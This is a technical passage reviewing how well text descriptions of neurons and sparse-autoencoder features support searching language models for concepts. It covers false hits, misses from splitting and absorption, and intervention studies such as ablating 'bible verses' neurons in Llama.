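Here pⱼ is the share of the top j sentences that express the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all concept sentences that are in the top j. A unit that fires just as strongly on unrelated text gets a low value.

Puri and colleagues applied these measures to 1,000 randomly chosen features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, for each of two autoencoders. With Neuronpedia's descriptions, the averages were:

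| Features in the autoencoder | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 65,536 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Clarity is the lowest of the three for both autoencoders, and one feature in the study shows how this can happen. It responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". The description is close enough for responsiveness and purity to be high. But when a language model writes texts about belts, they are mostly about the item of clothing, and the feature doesn't respond much. A user searching for clothing would get a false hit.

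The larger autoencoder does worse on all three measures. Puri and colleagues suspect that its features represent finer distinctions, which are harder to put into words. A larger database may therefore contain a closer match for the user's concept, but the description of that match is less likely to be accurate.

Searching neurons instead would not clearly be better. When Puri and colleagues described both kinds of unit in the same model with their own method, the neurons scored higher on clarity (0.67 against 0.57) but lower on responsiveness (0.74 against 0.78) and purity (0.61 against 0.69).

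They also tested the Transluce descriptions that Monitor searches. Many neurons with high simulation scores had low purity. The 10% of sampled neurons with the highest scores were only slightly better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. This comparison covers a much wider range of scores than Huang and colleagues' sample, and the score still made little difference. Removing low-scoring descriptions before a search would probably leave many false hits.

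The test may slightly understate the accuracy of these descriptions. Each one covers only one direction of a neuron's activation, but Puri and colleagues chose their sentences by the absolute size of the activation. Sentences that drive a neuron strongly in the other direction could count against a description that was not meant to cover them. This could account for some of the low purity, but it would not explain why the highest-scoring descriptions do hardly any better than the rest.

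### Coffee, coffins and other mislabelled features

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined individual SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B, using autoencoders and descriptions available through Neuronpedia. Their examples show what kinds of mistakes the descriptions can contain, which averages do not. They chose the examples to test claims about SAEs, not to represent all features, so the findings do not show how often these mistakes occur.

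Ronge and colleagues began with a feature in layer 18 described as "mentions of coffee and related terms", and it behaved much as that description suggests. It fires on "coffee" and "espresso" in an English passage, and on the corresponding words in German and Japanese translations. They also wrote sentences at four levels of relevance, from quantum physics to a cappuccino in a busy coffeehouse, and the feature's activation rose at each level. For most purposes it is a true hit, though it misses some specialist words, such as "ristretto" and "crema", and seems to respond slightly to part of the word "Coffin" when that word stands alone.

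A feature in layer 29 has an even simpler description, "references to coffee". It responds to the token "coff", which occurs in "coffeeshop" and also in "coffin". It did not fire in the passage about coffee where the layer-18 feature fired repeatedly. The word "coffee" by itself is a single token, so "coff" doesn't appear as a token in it. An explainer given many exemplars from text about coffee shops could easily describe the topic instead of the word fragment.

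Two other features, in layers 6 and 19, have exactly the same description, and both do fire on the coffee passage. All three tie in any search, so the ranking can't separate the false hit from the other two.

The feature for "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" has a similar problem. It fires on "Morocco", but also on words that share its first letters, such as "morsel" and "morals". Like the "bible" neurons that Choi and colleagues found active on unrelated text, it does respond to its concept, but it would be a poor detector of Morocco because it would also flag text containing those other words.

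The explainer seems to have based the description "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" on the exemplars' meaning and missed the word they had in common. The feature responds to "exposure" in all its senses, only some of which the description covers. It fires on the word in a sentence about loud noise, and just as readily in one about a photographer setting the exposure for a sunset.

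A description can also mislead by leaving out the context a unit needs. A layer-18 feature described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" does not fire on the word "coffee" alone. It fires mainly on what comes after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison". A user's decision to keep the feature could therefore depend on the test text, since the feature barely responds to a list of drinks but does respond to "a cup of coffee".

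The strangest example is a feature described as "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", which is active on 96.67% of all tokens. It would pass any test that used only text about climate change, so a user has to try it on unrelated text as well to find out that it is a false hit.

Ronge and colleagues found over 150 features across the model's 32 layers with "coffee" in their descriptions, and checked all of them on a list of coffee-related terms. Every feature was active on at least one token, so by that lenient standard a search for "coffee" would return no false hits. The results are worse by a stricter standard. For instance, the layer 27 feature for "words related to coffee" responded only to "frappuccino" and "arabica".

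The descriptions were also a poor guide to the differences between similar features. In layer 18, five features have descriptions that mention coffee, and Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to suit each description. For the feature about cafés and coffee culture, these included "barista" and "latte art". If the descriptions were accurate in detail, each feature should respond more strongly to its own ten terms than the other four features do. Only two of the five did. The feature described as being about wine and coffee had the second-lowest response of the five to its own terms.

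A description can also be true of a unit but too general to identify it. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE features that people had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 of them. According to notes beside some of these labels, the feature fires in algebra, in scientific text, or mainly on objects in prepositional phrases. A user who wants plural nouns in ordinary prose and searches only the labels could easily get a feature for plural nouns in algebra.

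This sample probably makes the problem look worse than it is in most databases. Thirteen of its fifteen most common labels mention singular or plural forms, so many of the features come from one small area of grammar. McCann expects automatic descriptions to collide at least as often as human ones, but did not test any.

### How rare concepts lower precision

A small error rate per unit can still ruin a list, because a search has far more irrelevant units to make errors about. Suppose a model has N units. Let p be the share that respond to the concept, s the share of those whose descriptions match the query, and f the share of all other units whose descriptions match it anyway. The search then returns

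- N · p · s units that respond to the concept, and
- N · (1 − p) · f units that do not.

Search precision is the first number divided by the sum of both. N cancels out:

precision = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 neurons. Suppose, for simplicity, that each has one description and that 0.1% of the neurons, or about 459, respond to the concept. If half of those have a matching description, the search finds about 229 of them. If 0.1% of the other 458,293 neurons match by mistake, the search also returns about 458 neurons that do not respond. Precision is then 229 ÷ 687, or about one third, even though the search correctly excludes 99.9% of the unresponsive neurons.

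With s and f unchanged, precision depends heavily on how common the concept's neurons are:

| Share of neurons that respond (p) | True hits | False hits | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,294 | 454 | 0.83 |
| 0.1% | 229 | 458 | 0.33 |
| 0.01% | 23 | 459 | 0.05 |

The number of false hits hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all neurons are irrelevant in every case. What changes is the number of true hits. Rewriting the formula as odds makes the relationship clearer:

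precision ÷ (1 − precision) = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [s ÷ f]

The first factor is the odds that a randomly chosen neuron responds to the concept, here 1 to 999. The second is how many times more likely a responsive neuron is to have a matching description than an unresponsive one, here 500. Their product gives odds of about 1 to 2 that a matching neuron responds, or a precision of about a third. Doubling s, the share of responsive neurons that match, or halving f, the share of unresponsive neurons that match, would raise precision to about a half. Raising s can't improve precision further, because every responsive neuron would already match, but reducing f to 0.01% would bring precision to 0.83. For a rare concept, avoiding wrong matches therefore helps precision more than finding the remaining responsive neurons.

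Monitor's limit of 500 would drop 187 of the example's 687 matches, but this would lower the share of false hits only if responsive neurons tended to rank higher. If rank were unrelated to relevance, the 500 would contain about 167 responsive neurons and 333 false hits.

The value of f varies by query, and 0.1% is probably too high for a specific word. Ronge and colleagues' roughly 150 coffee features come from a set of about a million, so only around 0.015% of the descriptions mention coffee, correctly or not. For a search on that word, f can't be much higher than this. Vague queries are more prone to false hits, because every unit with a catch-all description like "technical information" is a possible false hit for a query about technical documents.

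A user also cannot take f, the share of irrelevant neurons that end up with a matching description, from a published measure of description accuracy. Huang and colleagues' precision of 0.64, for example, is the share of named words on which a neuron fires. To find the precision of a particular list, the user has to test the units in that list.

### Testing the retrieved neurons as a group

Since users often work with many retrieved neurons at once, the group might detect a concept well even if its members do not. Huang and colleagues tested this for the same 300 descriptions. For each one, they took the N neurons with the most similar descriptions and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of their activations to predict whether the concept is present. They did the same with N randomly chosen neurons from a layer of the model. The average F1 scores were:

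| Neurons in the group | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by description | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Chosen at random | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Difference | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

A single neuron chosen by its description does better than four chosen at random. But the advantage of using descriptions shrinks quickly as the groups grow, and it is almost gone with 16 neurons.

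Huang and colleagues take the shrinking difference between the retrieved and random groups as a sign that the search has already found most of the relevant neurons. They may be right, which would mean that the later results contain more false hits. But the difference shrinks mostly because the random groups improve by 0.40, while the retrieved groups improve by 0.13. If a concept leaves weak traces in many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts, a trained probe can improve by combining those traces, even when no single neuron responds clearly to the concept. The later retrieved neurons might also add little to the probe because they carry much the same information as the earlier ones, even if all sixteen respond well to the concept.

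The shrinking difference shows that a probe's success is weak evidence for the quality of a search. A user who trains a probe on 16 retrieved neurons and gets an F1 of 0.73 might conclude that the search worked well, when 16 neurons picked at random would have given 0.69. The difference can't show how many of the 16 retrieved neurons are false hits, or whether the group affects the model's output, which Huang and colleagues tested separately. To find the false hits, the user would have to test each neuron separately on text with and without the concept.

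## Misses: relevant units that the search does not return

Testing the retrieved units can't show which relevant ones the search missed. Identifying those would take a list of every unit relevant to the concept, and nobody has one for any language model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out that researchers have neither a complete inventory of a language model's concepts nor a complete record of which units go with which concepts.

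### Estimating recall with a substitute list

Without a full list of the units relevant to a concept, researchers in practice have to estimate recall by using a substitute list and calculating the share of its units that the search returned.

One substitute is a list of the units that fire more on text with the concept than on text without it. This list will include units that respond to something that merely accompanies the concept, such as the archaic English of many Bible translations, and it will leave out units for forms of the concept that the test text doesn't contain.

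Another way is to ablate units and keep those whose removal changes the model's behaviour. This misses units whose job other units can do, and the result depends on where in the model the units are ablated. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) ablated SAE features of Gemma 2 2B while the model named the first letter of a word. Past layer 17, ablating features at the word itself had little effect, because attention had already moved the letter information to the end of the prompt. An ablation test there would find almost no spelling features, even if some still responded to spelling.

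Researchers can also generate artificial activity from concepts they choose, train an autoencoder on it and check which features it learns. This gives them a complete list of the concepts to look for, but the concepts are only as complicated as the researchers made them. Chanin and colleagues' simplest version had four concepts, with directions at right angles to one another. Each concept was either absent or present at a strength of exactly 1.

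The choice of substitute can greatly change the estimate. In the earlier invented example, a search returned 12 of the 60 neurons that fire on Bible verses, a recall of 0.2. If an activation test picks up all 60 plus 40 neurons for archaic English, none of which the search returned, estimated recall falls to 12 out of 100, or 0.12. If an ablation test instead finds only eight of the 60, and the search returned six of those, the estimate is 6 out of 8, or 0.75.

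### Descriptions in other words or at another level

A search can miss a unit whose description is accurate. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes one feature of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet as "Transit infrastructure". Its exemplars mention a bridge that every train line has to cross, the approaches to bridges and tunnels, and an aqueduct. Someone searching for "bridges" would probably want this feature, but every description that contains the word could rank above it. A search for one famous landmark could miss "Monuments and popular tourist attractions" in the same way.

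The explainer may also describe the wrong aspect of the exemplars. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system for diagnosing bad descriptions, distinguishes descriptions that omit a shared topic or tone from those that omit a shared surface pattern, such as a word fragment. In one of its surface-pattern examples, a feature fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". If an explainer described this feature as "personal correspondence", a search for "spelling mistakes" would miss it.

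Better explainers would not prevent every miss of this kind. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data in which the concepts were overlapping clusters of points. For each concept, they found the combination of features that matched it best, then checked which concept best described that combination. Often it was a different concept, mostly when the original was broad, meaning that every feature that covered all of it also covered all of another concept. For broad concepts, the best description named a different concept in 83% of cases with one type of autoencoder and 80% with another, compared with 2.5% and 4.8% for narrow concepts lying inside a broader one's region. A search for a broad concept would therefore usually have missed the features that represent it best, even though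 no language model wrote the labels and each was the best available by F1.

Something similar happens in a real model. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and, for each letter, took the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter, and most were broader. The feature for B, for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to respond to a B somewhere near the start. An explainer given many such exemplars might well describe the feature as responding to programming names.

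Some concepts correspond only to a combination of features. In the same model, one feature fires on forms of "add" and another on verbs to do with sorting. Both fire on "add", "insert" and "delete", so the combination could help someone find commands that edit a list. A search for "editing a list" might return neither, since neither has that meaning by itself.

### Several meanings, or no description

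A polysemantic unit is easy to miss when its description names only one of its meanings. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of all tokens. If the Socrates passages produce slightly stronger activations, all the exemplars may be about Socrates, and a search for "Los Angeles" will miss the feature. Random test passages would rarely reveal the second meaning, just as they rarely reveal that a description is too broad.

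A search can't return units without descriptions, because the tool has no text to embed. This can exclude whole layers. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) reports that autoencoders exist for all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, but that Neuronpedia offers descriptions for only four. A search on the site therefore covers about 6% of the model's layers, and a user who finds nothing has learned little about the other 58.

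A feature may also lack a description because it never fired while the builder was collecting exemplars. Templeton and colleagues count a feature as dead if it does not fire on a sample of ten million tokens. By this definition, about 2% of the features in their smallest autoencoder were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which had 34 million features. Most dead features are probably useless, so leaving them out should reduce recall only slightly. But a feature for something very rare could also meet this definition. If it fires on average once in 50 million tokens, it has about an 82% chance of not firing in the sample.

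### Splitting: one concept, several features

A search can also miss SAE features because of how the autoencoder divides up a concept. Chanin and colleagues studied this with spelling, where the correct answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word and trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activity. Then they looked for the features that best matched each probe.

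For the letter L, one autoencoder had two such features, one that fires on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and one that fires on tokens starting with a capital "L". To detect splits like this, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a concept as split if an extra feature raised F1 by more than 0.03. Adding the second feature clearly raised F1 for L but barely changed it for N.

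This kind of split does little harm if both descriptions mention the letter, but the letter may not be obvious from the exemplars. The lower-case feature's exemplars include part of a Slavic word, part of a Scandinavian surname and an HTML tag for a list item. The capital-letter feature's exemplars include "LC", "LIFT" and "LF-Net", which an explainer could reasonably describe as abbreviations. If the descriptions leave out the letter, a search for "words starting with L" would miss one or both features.

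Feature splitting can also leave no general feature to find. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature, which may split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. A search for "punctuation" then has to match three narrower descriptions, and a short list of results may omit some of them.

Sometimes a concept is split between features in an arbitrary way that no description could capture. Kim and colleagues give the example of two features that fire on arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms. Each looks like a good mathematics feature by itself, so checking them one at a time doesn't reveal the split. A user who takes only the top match gets part of the concept, with no sign that another feature covers the rest.

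### Absorption: a general feature with gaps

Absorption is harder to notice because the search still returns a plausible general feature. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found feature 6510, which fires on most tokens that start with S and detects them with an F1 of 0.81. On "short", feature 1085 fires instead. It also fires on other forms of the word, such as "SHORT".

Feature 1085 also carries information about the first letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other S-words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other feature did. Ablating it had no significant effect once Chanin and colleagues had removed the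 part of it that lies along the probe's direction.

A search for "words starting with S" would therefore return feature 6510. It would probably miss feature 1085, the one that matters for the word "short", because that feature's description is likely to be about the word itself.

Training rewards this arrangement. Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The model's activity is a on other S-words and a + b on "short". Suppose the general feature reads along a − δb and writes a, while the specific feature reads along b and writes b + δa. The number δ, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of absorption. On "short", the general feature has an activation of 1 − δ and the specific one has an activation of 1, so the autoencoder rebuilds

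(1 − δ)·a + 1·(b + δa) = a + b

The result is exact whatever the value of δ. But training also penalises the total activation, which on "short" is (1 − δ) + 1 = 2 − δ. Averaged over all inputs, the penalty is proportional to

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of inputs with both concepts and p₁₀ the share with only the general one. The penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the general feature is completely silent on "short".

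Chanin and colleagues saw this happen with their four planted concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. The researchers then changed the data so that a specific concept, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only together with a general one, present in 25%. By the formula, full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25, and the trained autoencoder did absorb the general concept. Its feature for the general concept did not activate when the specific concept was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs it should have covered.

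Absorption appeared in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. To measure it, they looked at words that the probe classified correctly but for which none of the letter's main features activated. They counted a word as a case of absorption only if one other feature pointed slightly in the probe's direction and had a much larger ablation effect than the rest. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe correctly identified as starting with the letter. This rate is probably too low, since it excludes cases where several features absorb the letter together or the main feature still activates weakly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the published rates apply to this spelling task and this metric, so they may not hold for concepts like deception or scripture.

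Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the absorbing features can be numerous and hard to guess. In one autoencoder, the main feature for S missed 682 tokens that start with S. A feature for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them, but also on tokens that don't start with S, such as "estanding". Elsewhere, most absorbing features represented a word or stem, often along with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Each accounted for only about 1% of the main feature's misses, but together they accounted for 50% to 71%. To find them all, a search for "starts with H" would have to match dozens of descriptions of particular words.

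New training methods may reduce absorption. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports consistently less of it in two models when training disrupts the patterns of words that occur together in the text. Existing databases would need new autoencoders and new descriptions to benefit.

### Descriptions of only the strongest activations

Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general concept vary a little in their artificial data, its feature sometimes still fired weakly alongside the specific concept. Its activation was 1.00 when the general concept occurred alone at full strength and 0.22 when the specific concept was also present. With both present, the feature stopped firing only when the general concept was weaker, for example at a strength of 0.75. If an explainer is given only the strongest activations,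 its description will leave out the weak ones, and a search for the specific concept will miss a feature that responds weakly to it. Such weak responses can still affect the model's behaviour, as Choi and colleagues found for neurons.

Strong exemplars also don't show where a feature stops firing. Karne tested this on Gemma 3 27B with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. He chose features that fired at the end of both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia descriptions were about content. These features failed to fire on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English rewording. They also failed to fire on Serbian in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as on the same text in Latin script. The fourfold figure is an upper bound, because Karne selected the features for firing on English and Russian. Still, someone checking how a model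 handles a topic in Serbian could retrieve features that often don't fire on Serbian text. Any features that represent the topic in Serbian instead may have descriptions that mention only the language.

### Starting from behaviour and reading the descriptions

Two studies from November 2026 chose features by their activations and only then looked up their descriptions on Neuronpedia. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, wanted to select good examples for training models to follow instructions. They ran two instruction datasets through Gemma 3 12B and ranked 65,536 features of its layer 24 by

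importance = average activation × length of the feature's decoder vector ÷ entropy of its non-zero activations

The entropy is high when a feature's strength varies a lot, so the ranking favours features that are frequent, strong and steady. Both datasets produced the same top four:

| Feature | Description | Activation records |
|---|---|---|
| 1198 | possessive 's | none |
| 480 | numbers after quotes | available |
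| 329 | none | none |
| 1067 | quotation marks followed by numbers | none |

Three of the four units have a description, but only feature 480 also has exemplars to check it against. Those exemplars don't clearly fit the description. The feature fires strongly on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's".

A search for "following instructions" probably wouldn't return any of these features. That may not be a failure of the search, because the importance formula doesn't compare instruction data with other text, so a feature that fires steadily on punctuation in any text could rank highly. Training on examples chosen with the help of these features gave better combined scores than training on random examples, but this doesn't show that the features represent instruction-following.

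The other study does make a comparison. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 27B score news summaries on four criteria. They recorded the features of layer 53 just before the model gave each score, and selected those that fired disproportionately on summaries that experts had rated highly, or on summaries they had rated poorly. They then searched the features' descriptions for words related to the criteria:

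| Criterion | Features selected | With a description | With a matching word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 74 | 57 | 9 |
| Consistency | 87 | 69 | 14 |
| Fluency | 42 | 35 | 7 |
| Relevance | 79 | 59 | 8 |
| Total | 282 | 220 | 38 |

The 282 entries include a feature once for each criterion it was selected for, so there are only 140 distinct features. Of these, 113 have a description and 27 have none. Of the 220 entries with a description, 182 (83%) contain no matching word, and most of the 38 matches are accidental. For example, "Code structure delimiters" matches on "structure". Only a few descriptions, such as "generate coherent text" and "errors and mistakes", are clearly relevant. Among the distinct features, 36 have descriptions about numbers or quantities and 21 about code or markup.

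If these selected features were the full list of relevant units, a search for the same words would have a recall of at most 38 out of 282, or 0.13. But the list comes from activations, so it may include features that correlate with quality without representing it. Chance alone doesn't explain the selection, because when Haldar and colleagues shuffled the expert ratings, only two to five features per criterion passed, compared with 42 to 87 for the real ratings. But a feature could correlate with quality for another reason. For example, one feature is described as "numerical rating '3'". If it helps the model produce a 3, it would fire more on poor summaries, since the study counts expert ratings of 1 to 3 as low. Its description would then be accurate, and a search for "coherence" should not return it.

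Other descriptions may be poor, or may be accurate only for the kind of text they were based on. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, wrote all of them from exemplars in general web text, which contains few passages where a model is about to grade a summary. A feature that fires on arithmetic in web pages could have a different role during grading. Haldar and colleagues' evidence is correlational, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Exemplars from the grading task would show whether a description is too narrow, and ablating the feature during grading would show whether the score depends on it.

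## Whether neurons found by description affect what the model does

Three research teams have chosen neurons by their descriptions and then changed the neurons' activations to see whether the model behaves differently. Two made a model more accurate this way. The third found that neurons chosen by description mostly had no more effect than ones chosen at random. The tests measured different things, which explains much of the disagreement.

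### Deleting text neurons from an image classifier

The earliest test used image models. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, built MILAN, a system that describes a neuron from the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. MILAN looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

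Here E is the set of exemplars, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe the marked regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d regardless of the neuron. The second term favours specific descriptions over phrases that fit almost anything.

Hernandez and colleagues first used the descriptions to check whether image classifiers still learn to detect faces when trained on datasets whose publishers blurred every face for privacy. They described the same neurons in 12 classifiers trained on blurred images and in matching classifiers trained on ordinary ones, then inspected every neuron whose description contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth". They found 213 face neurons in the ordinary models and 142 in those trained on blurred images, so blurring removed only about a third. Several of the remaining neurons seemed to respond mainly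 to women's faces or to Asian faces.

The audit shows that the neurons respond to faces, but not that the classifiers use these neurons, because the team did not switch them off. Checking the matches by hand removes false hits but does not find neurons that the search missed. A face neuron described as "people" would not match any of the five keywords, so both counts may be too low.

To test editing, Hernandez and colleagues trained a small image classifier, ResNet18, on 1,000 images of each of ten kinds of object. Half the images had the correct class name written in the top-left corner, so the model could learn to rely on the name instead of the object. They then tested it on images with a randomly chosen class name in the corner, usually the wrong one. The model classified 58.8% of these correctly, compared with 69.9% of images without the misleading text.

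A search for descriptions containing "text", "word" or "letter" matched 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. The team deleted each one separately and measured how much accuracy fell on held-out images like those used in training. They then deleted the neurons cumulatively, starting with those whose removal had done the least harm. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the misleading images had risen by 4.9 points to 63.7%, which closes 44% of the gap. As a control, they sorted all 1,024 neurons in the same way and deleted them in order. Accuracy rose by less than one point, so the keyword search contributed to the larger gain.

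The 4.9-point gain is a best case, because the team chose how many neurons to delete (13) by looking at accuracy on the misleading images. When they used only the held-out images to decide when to stop, they deleted eight neurons and gained 3.1 points.

The gain also came from only 4% of the neurons that the search returned, and the team needed a further test to identify them. That test may have missed some of the most important ones. Half of the held-out images probably had the correct name in the corner, as in training, so deleting a neuron that the model relied on to read names would have lowered accuracy on those images and placed that neuron late in the order.

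In another experiment, Hernandez and colleagues deleted neurons from a standard ResNet18 in an order based on the wording of their descriptions. Compared with random deletion, accuracy fell faster when they started with neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions, and more slowly when they started with neurons whose descriptions combined very different words, such as "dog faces and cupcakes". Descriptions therefore give some indication of how much a neuron matters, but this may be partly because they reflect its layer. Neurons described with adjectives are most common in early layers, and those described with dissimilar words in late ones, so deleting either kind also concentrates the deletions in particular layers.

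### Swapping activations in GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses its neurons for the concepts in GPT-4's descriptions. They used an interchange intervention, which runs the model on a base prompt but gives the chosen neurons the activations they had on a source prompt. If the base is "The capital of Canada is" and the source is "The capital of France is", the model should answer "Paris" if the chosen neurons represent which country the prompt mentions.

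The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of prompt pairs for which this happens:

IIA = pairs where the altered run on b gives the answer for s ÷ all pairs

Huang and colleagues then extended the measure to rankings. A method ranks the neurons in a given set, such as one layer, by how likely they are to represent the concept, and IIA@K is the accuracy after swapping the top K% of them. They measured IIA@K at K = 1, 6, 12, 25, 50, 75 and 100.

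They chose six concepts that together cover about 27% of the descriptions, and wrote two tasks for each:

| Concept | Share of descriptions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | converting miles to kilometres; judging which of two years is later |
| Verbs | 9% | putting a verb in the past tense; telling verbs that take an object from those that don't |
| Locations | 4% | naming a country's capital; naming a landmark's city |
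| Names of people | 1% | choosing "he" or "she"; naming a politician's office |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | matching a verb's tense to a time phrase; naming the next day |
| Plurals | 0.1% | choosing "was" or "were"; choosing a pronoun |

Each task had 256 random pairs, made from at least 30 words or phrases that GPT-2 XL handled correctly. In the first 24 layers, the team swapped activations at the word for the concept, such as "Canada". In later layers, they swapped activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

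Huang and colleagues ranked neurons by GPT-4's descriptions and their scores, by activation, and at random. The activation ranking favoured neurons that were highly active on words for the concept but not on the other words in the prompts. It did far better than the other two. The description ranking did about as well as the random one on most tasks. Numbers were the only exception, and even there it did much worse than the activation ranking. The researchers conclude that choosing neurons at random would work about as well as using these descriptions to decide which weights to edit.

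The effects they found came from large groups of neurons. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations correlated best with the concept accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. In GPT-2 XL, that is 1,280 of the layer's 6,400 neurons. In middle and later layers, swapping had an effect only when they swapped several consecutive layers together. They found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer as its description would predict.

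The test may have made the descriptions look worse than they are, because for the rarest concepts even the smallest group was larger than the number of matching descriptions. The top 1% of a layer is 64 neurons, but only about six neurons per layer have a description about plurals, if those descriptions are spread evenly over the layers. Most of the 64 would then have descriptions about something else, so a result close to random would not be surprising. Numbers, which did better than random, also have the most descriptions, at about 830 per layer. But a shortage of descriptions can't be the whole explanation, because verbs have nearly 600 per layer and still did no better than random.

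The activation ranking also had an advantage because the team calculated it from the test prompts, while a search has to select neurons before the prompts the user will care about are known.

A more basic limitation is that swapping only tests neurons whose activations differ between the two prompts. A neuron that fires equally strongly on every country would fit the description "countries" perfectly, but swapping its activation between the Canada and France prompts would change nothing. The neuron might still matter, for example if later layers use it to detect that the question is about a country. The test therefore shows that the described neurons mostly don't carry the particular country, verb or name, but not that the model would answer equally well without them.

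### Zeroing "bible verses" neurons in Llama

Transluce's best-known demonstration of Monitor concerns a mistake several language models make when they judge 9.11 bigger than 9.8. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, recounts how the tool points out groups of active neurons that seem out of place. For this question, it showed neurons described as relating to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. These descriptions suggest that the model might be treating the numbers as dates or verse references. That could explain the error, since 11 September comes after 8 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

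In their 2024 write-up of Monitor, Meng, Huang and colleagues at Transluce tested whether neurons found by description affect the model's answers to 1,280 number-comparison questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 55% of them correctly, little better than guessing between the two numbers. When the team ablated the 500 neurons whose descriptions were nearest to "bible verses", accuracy rose to 76%. This removed nearly half of the errors by changing about 0.1% of the model's MLP neurons. With random sets of neurons, accuracy stayed between 54% and 57%. The write-up gives the result for a combined set of neurons as 79% in one place and 77% in another.

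The 21-point gain is too large to be due to chance. If the questions are independent, an accuracy near 55% on 1,280 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The results for random neurons are therefore consistent with no effect. Ablating the neurons for some other concepts did not help either, so the gain must depend on which neurons the search retrieved, not only on how many the team switched off.

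The team chose the concepts after looking at the model's activity on the same examples, so the result does not show how often a query would help if the user chose it in advance. Random neurons are also a weak control, because many of them are probably almost inactive on these questions, so setting them to zero changes little. By contrast, the team noticed the Bible neurons because neurons of that kind were active. A stricter control would use random neurons from the same layers with similar activations on the questions.

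The result also doesn't establish that the model was representing scripture. Transluce's own work on descriptions suggests two alternatives. Since some "bible" neurons are also active on unrelated text, the neurons that matter here may have a broader role, such as responding to any pair of numbers with punctuation between them. Or a neuron could get its description from firing strongly on verses, but affect number comparison through weaker activity that its exemplars don't cover. In both cases, the search would have found useful neurons even though their descriptions didn't explain why they were useful.

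What the experiment does show is that the 500 neurons, taken together, were making the model worse at these comparisons. It can't show that each of them was. Many different sets of individual effects would produce the same total:

- 25 neurons cause the whole gain and 475 do nothing.
- All 500 contribute a little.
- 300 neurons cause errors, 100 do nothing and 100 help the model to answer correctly, so leaving those 100 alone would have raised accuracy further.

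If relevant neurons are those that contribute to the error, search precision is 0.05, 1.0 and 0.6 respectively, and accuracy is 76% each time.

The third possibility is realistic. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) examined the 16 neurons that a common estimate ranked as most helpful to the correct answer. Changing some of these neurons individually lowered the model's score for the correct answer. The effects were also not proportional to the size of the change. If a ranking designed to estimate causal effects includes neurons that work in the wrong direction, a ranking of descriptions is likely to include some too.

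Testing the neurons one at a time would take 500 runs through the 1,280 questions, or 640,000 answers, which is feasible for a model of this size. But it would miss neurons that duplicate one another's effects. Ablating the neurons in blocks, such as the top 100 matches and then the next 100, would take fewer runs and show whether the lower-ranked neurons contribute anything.

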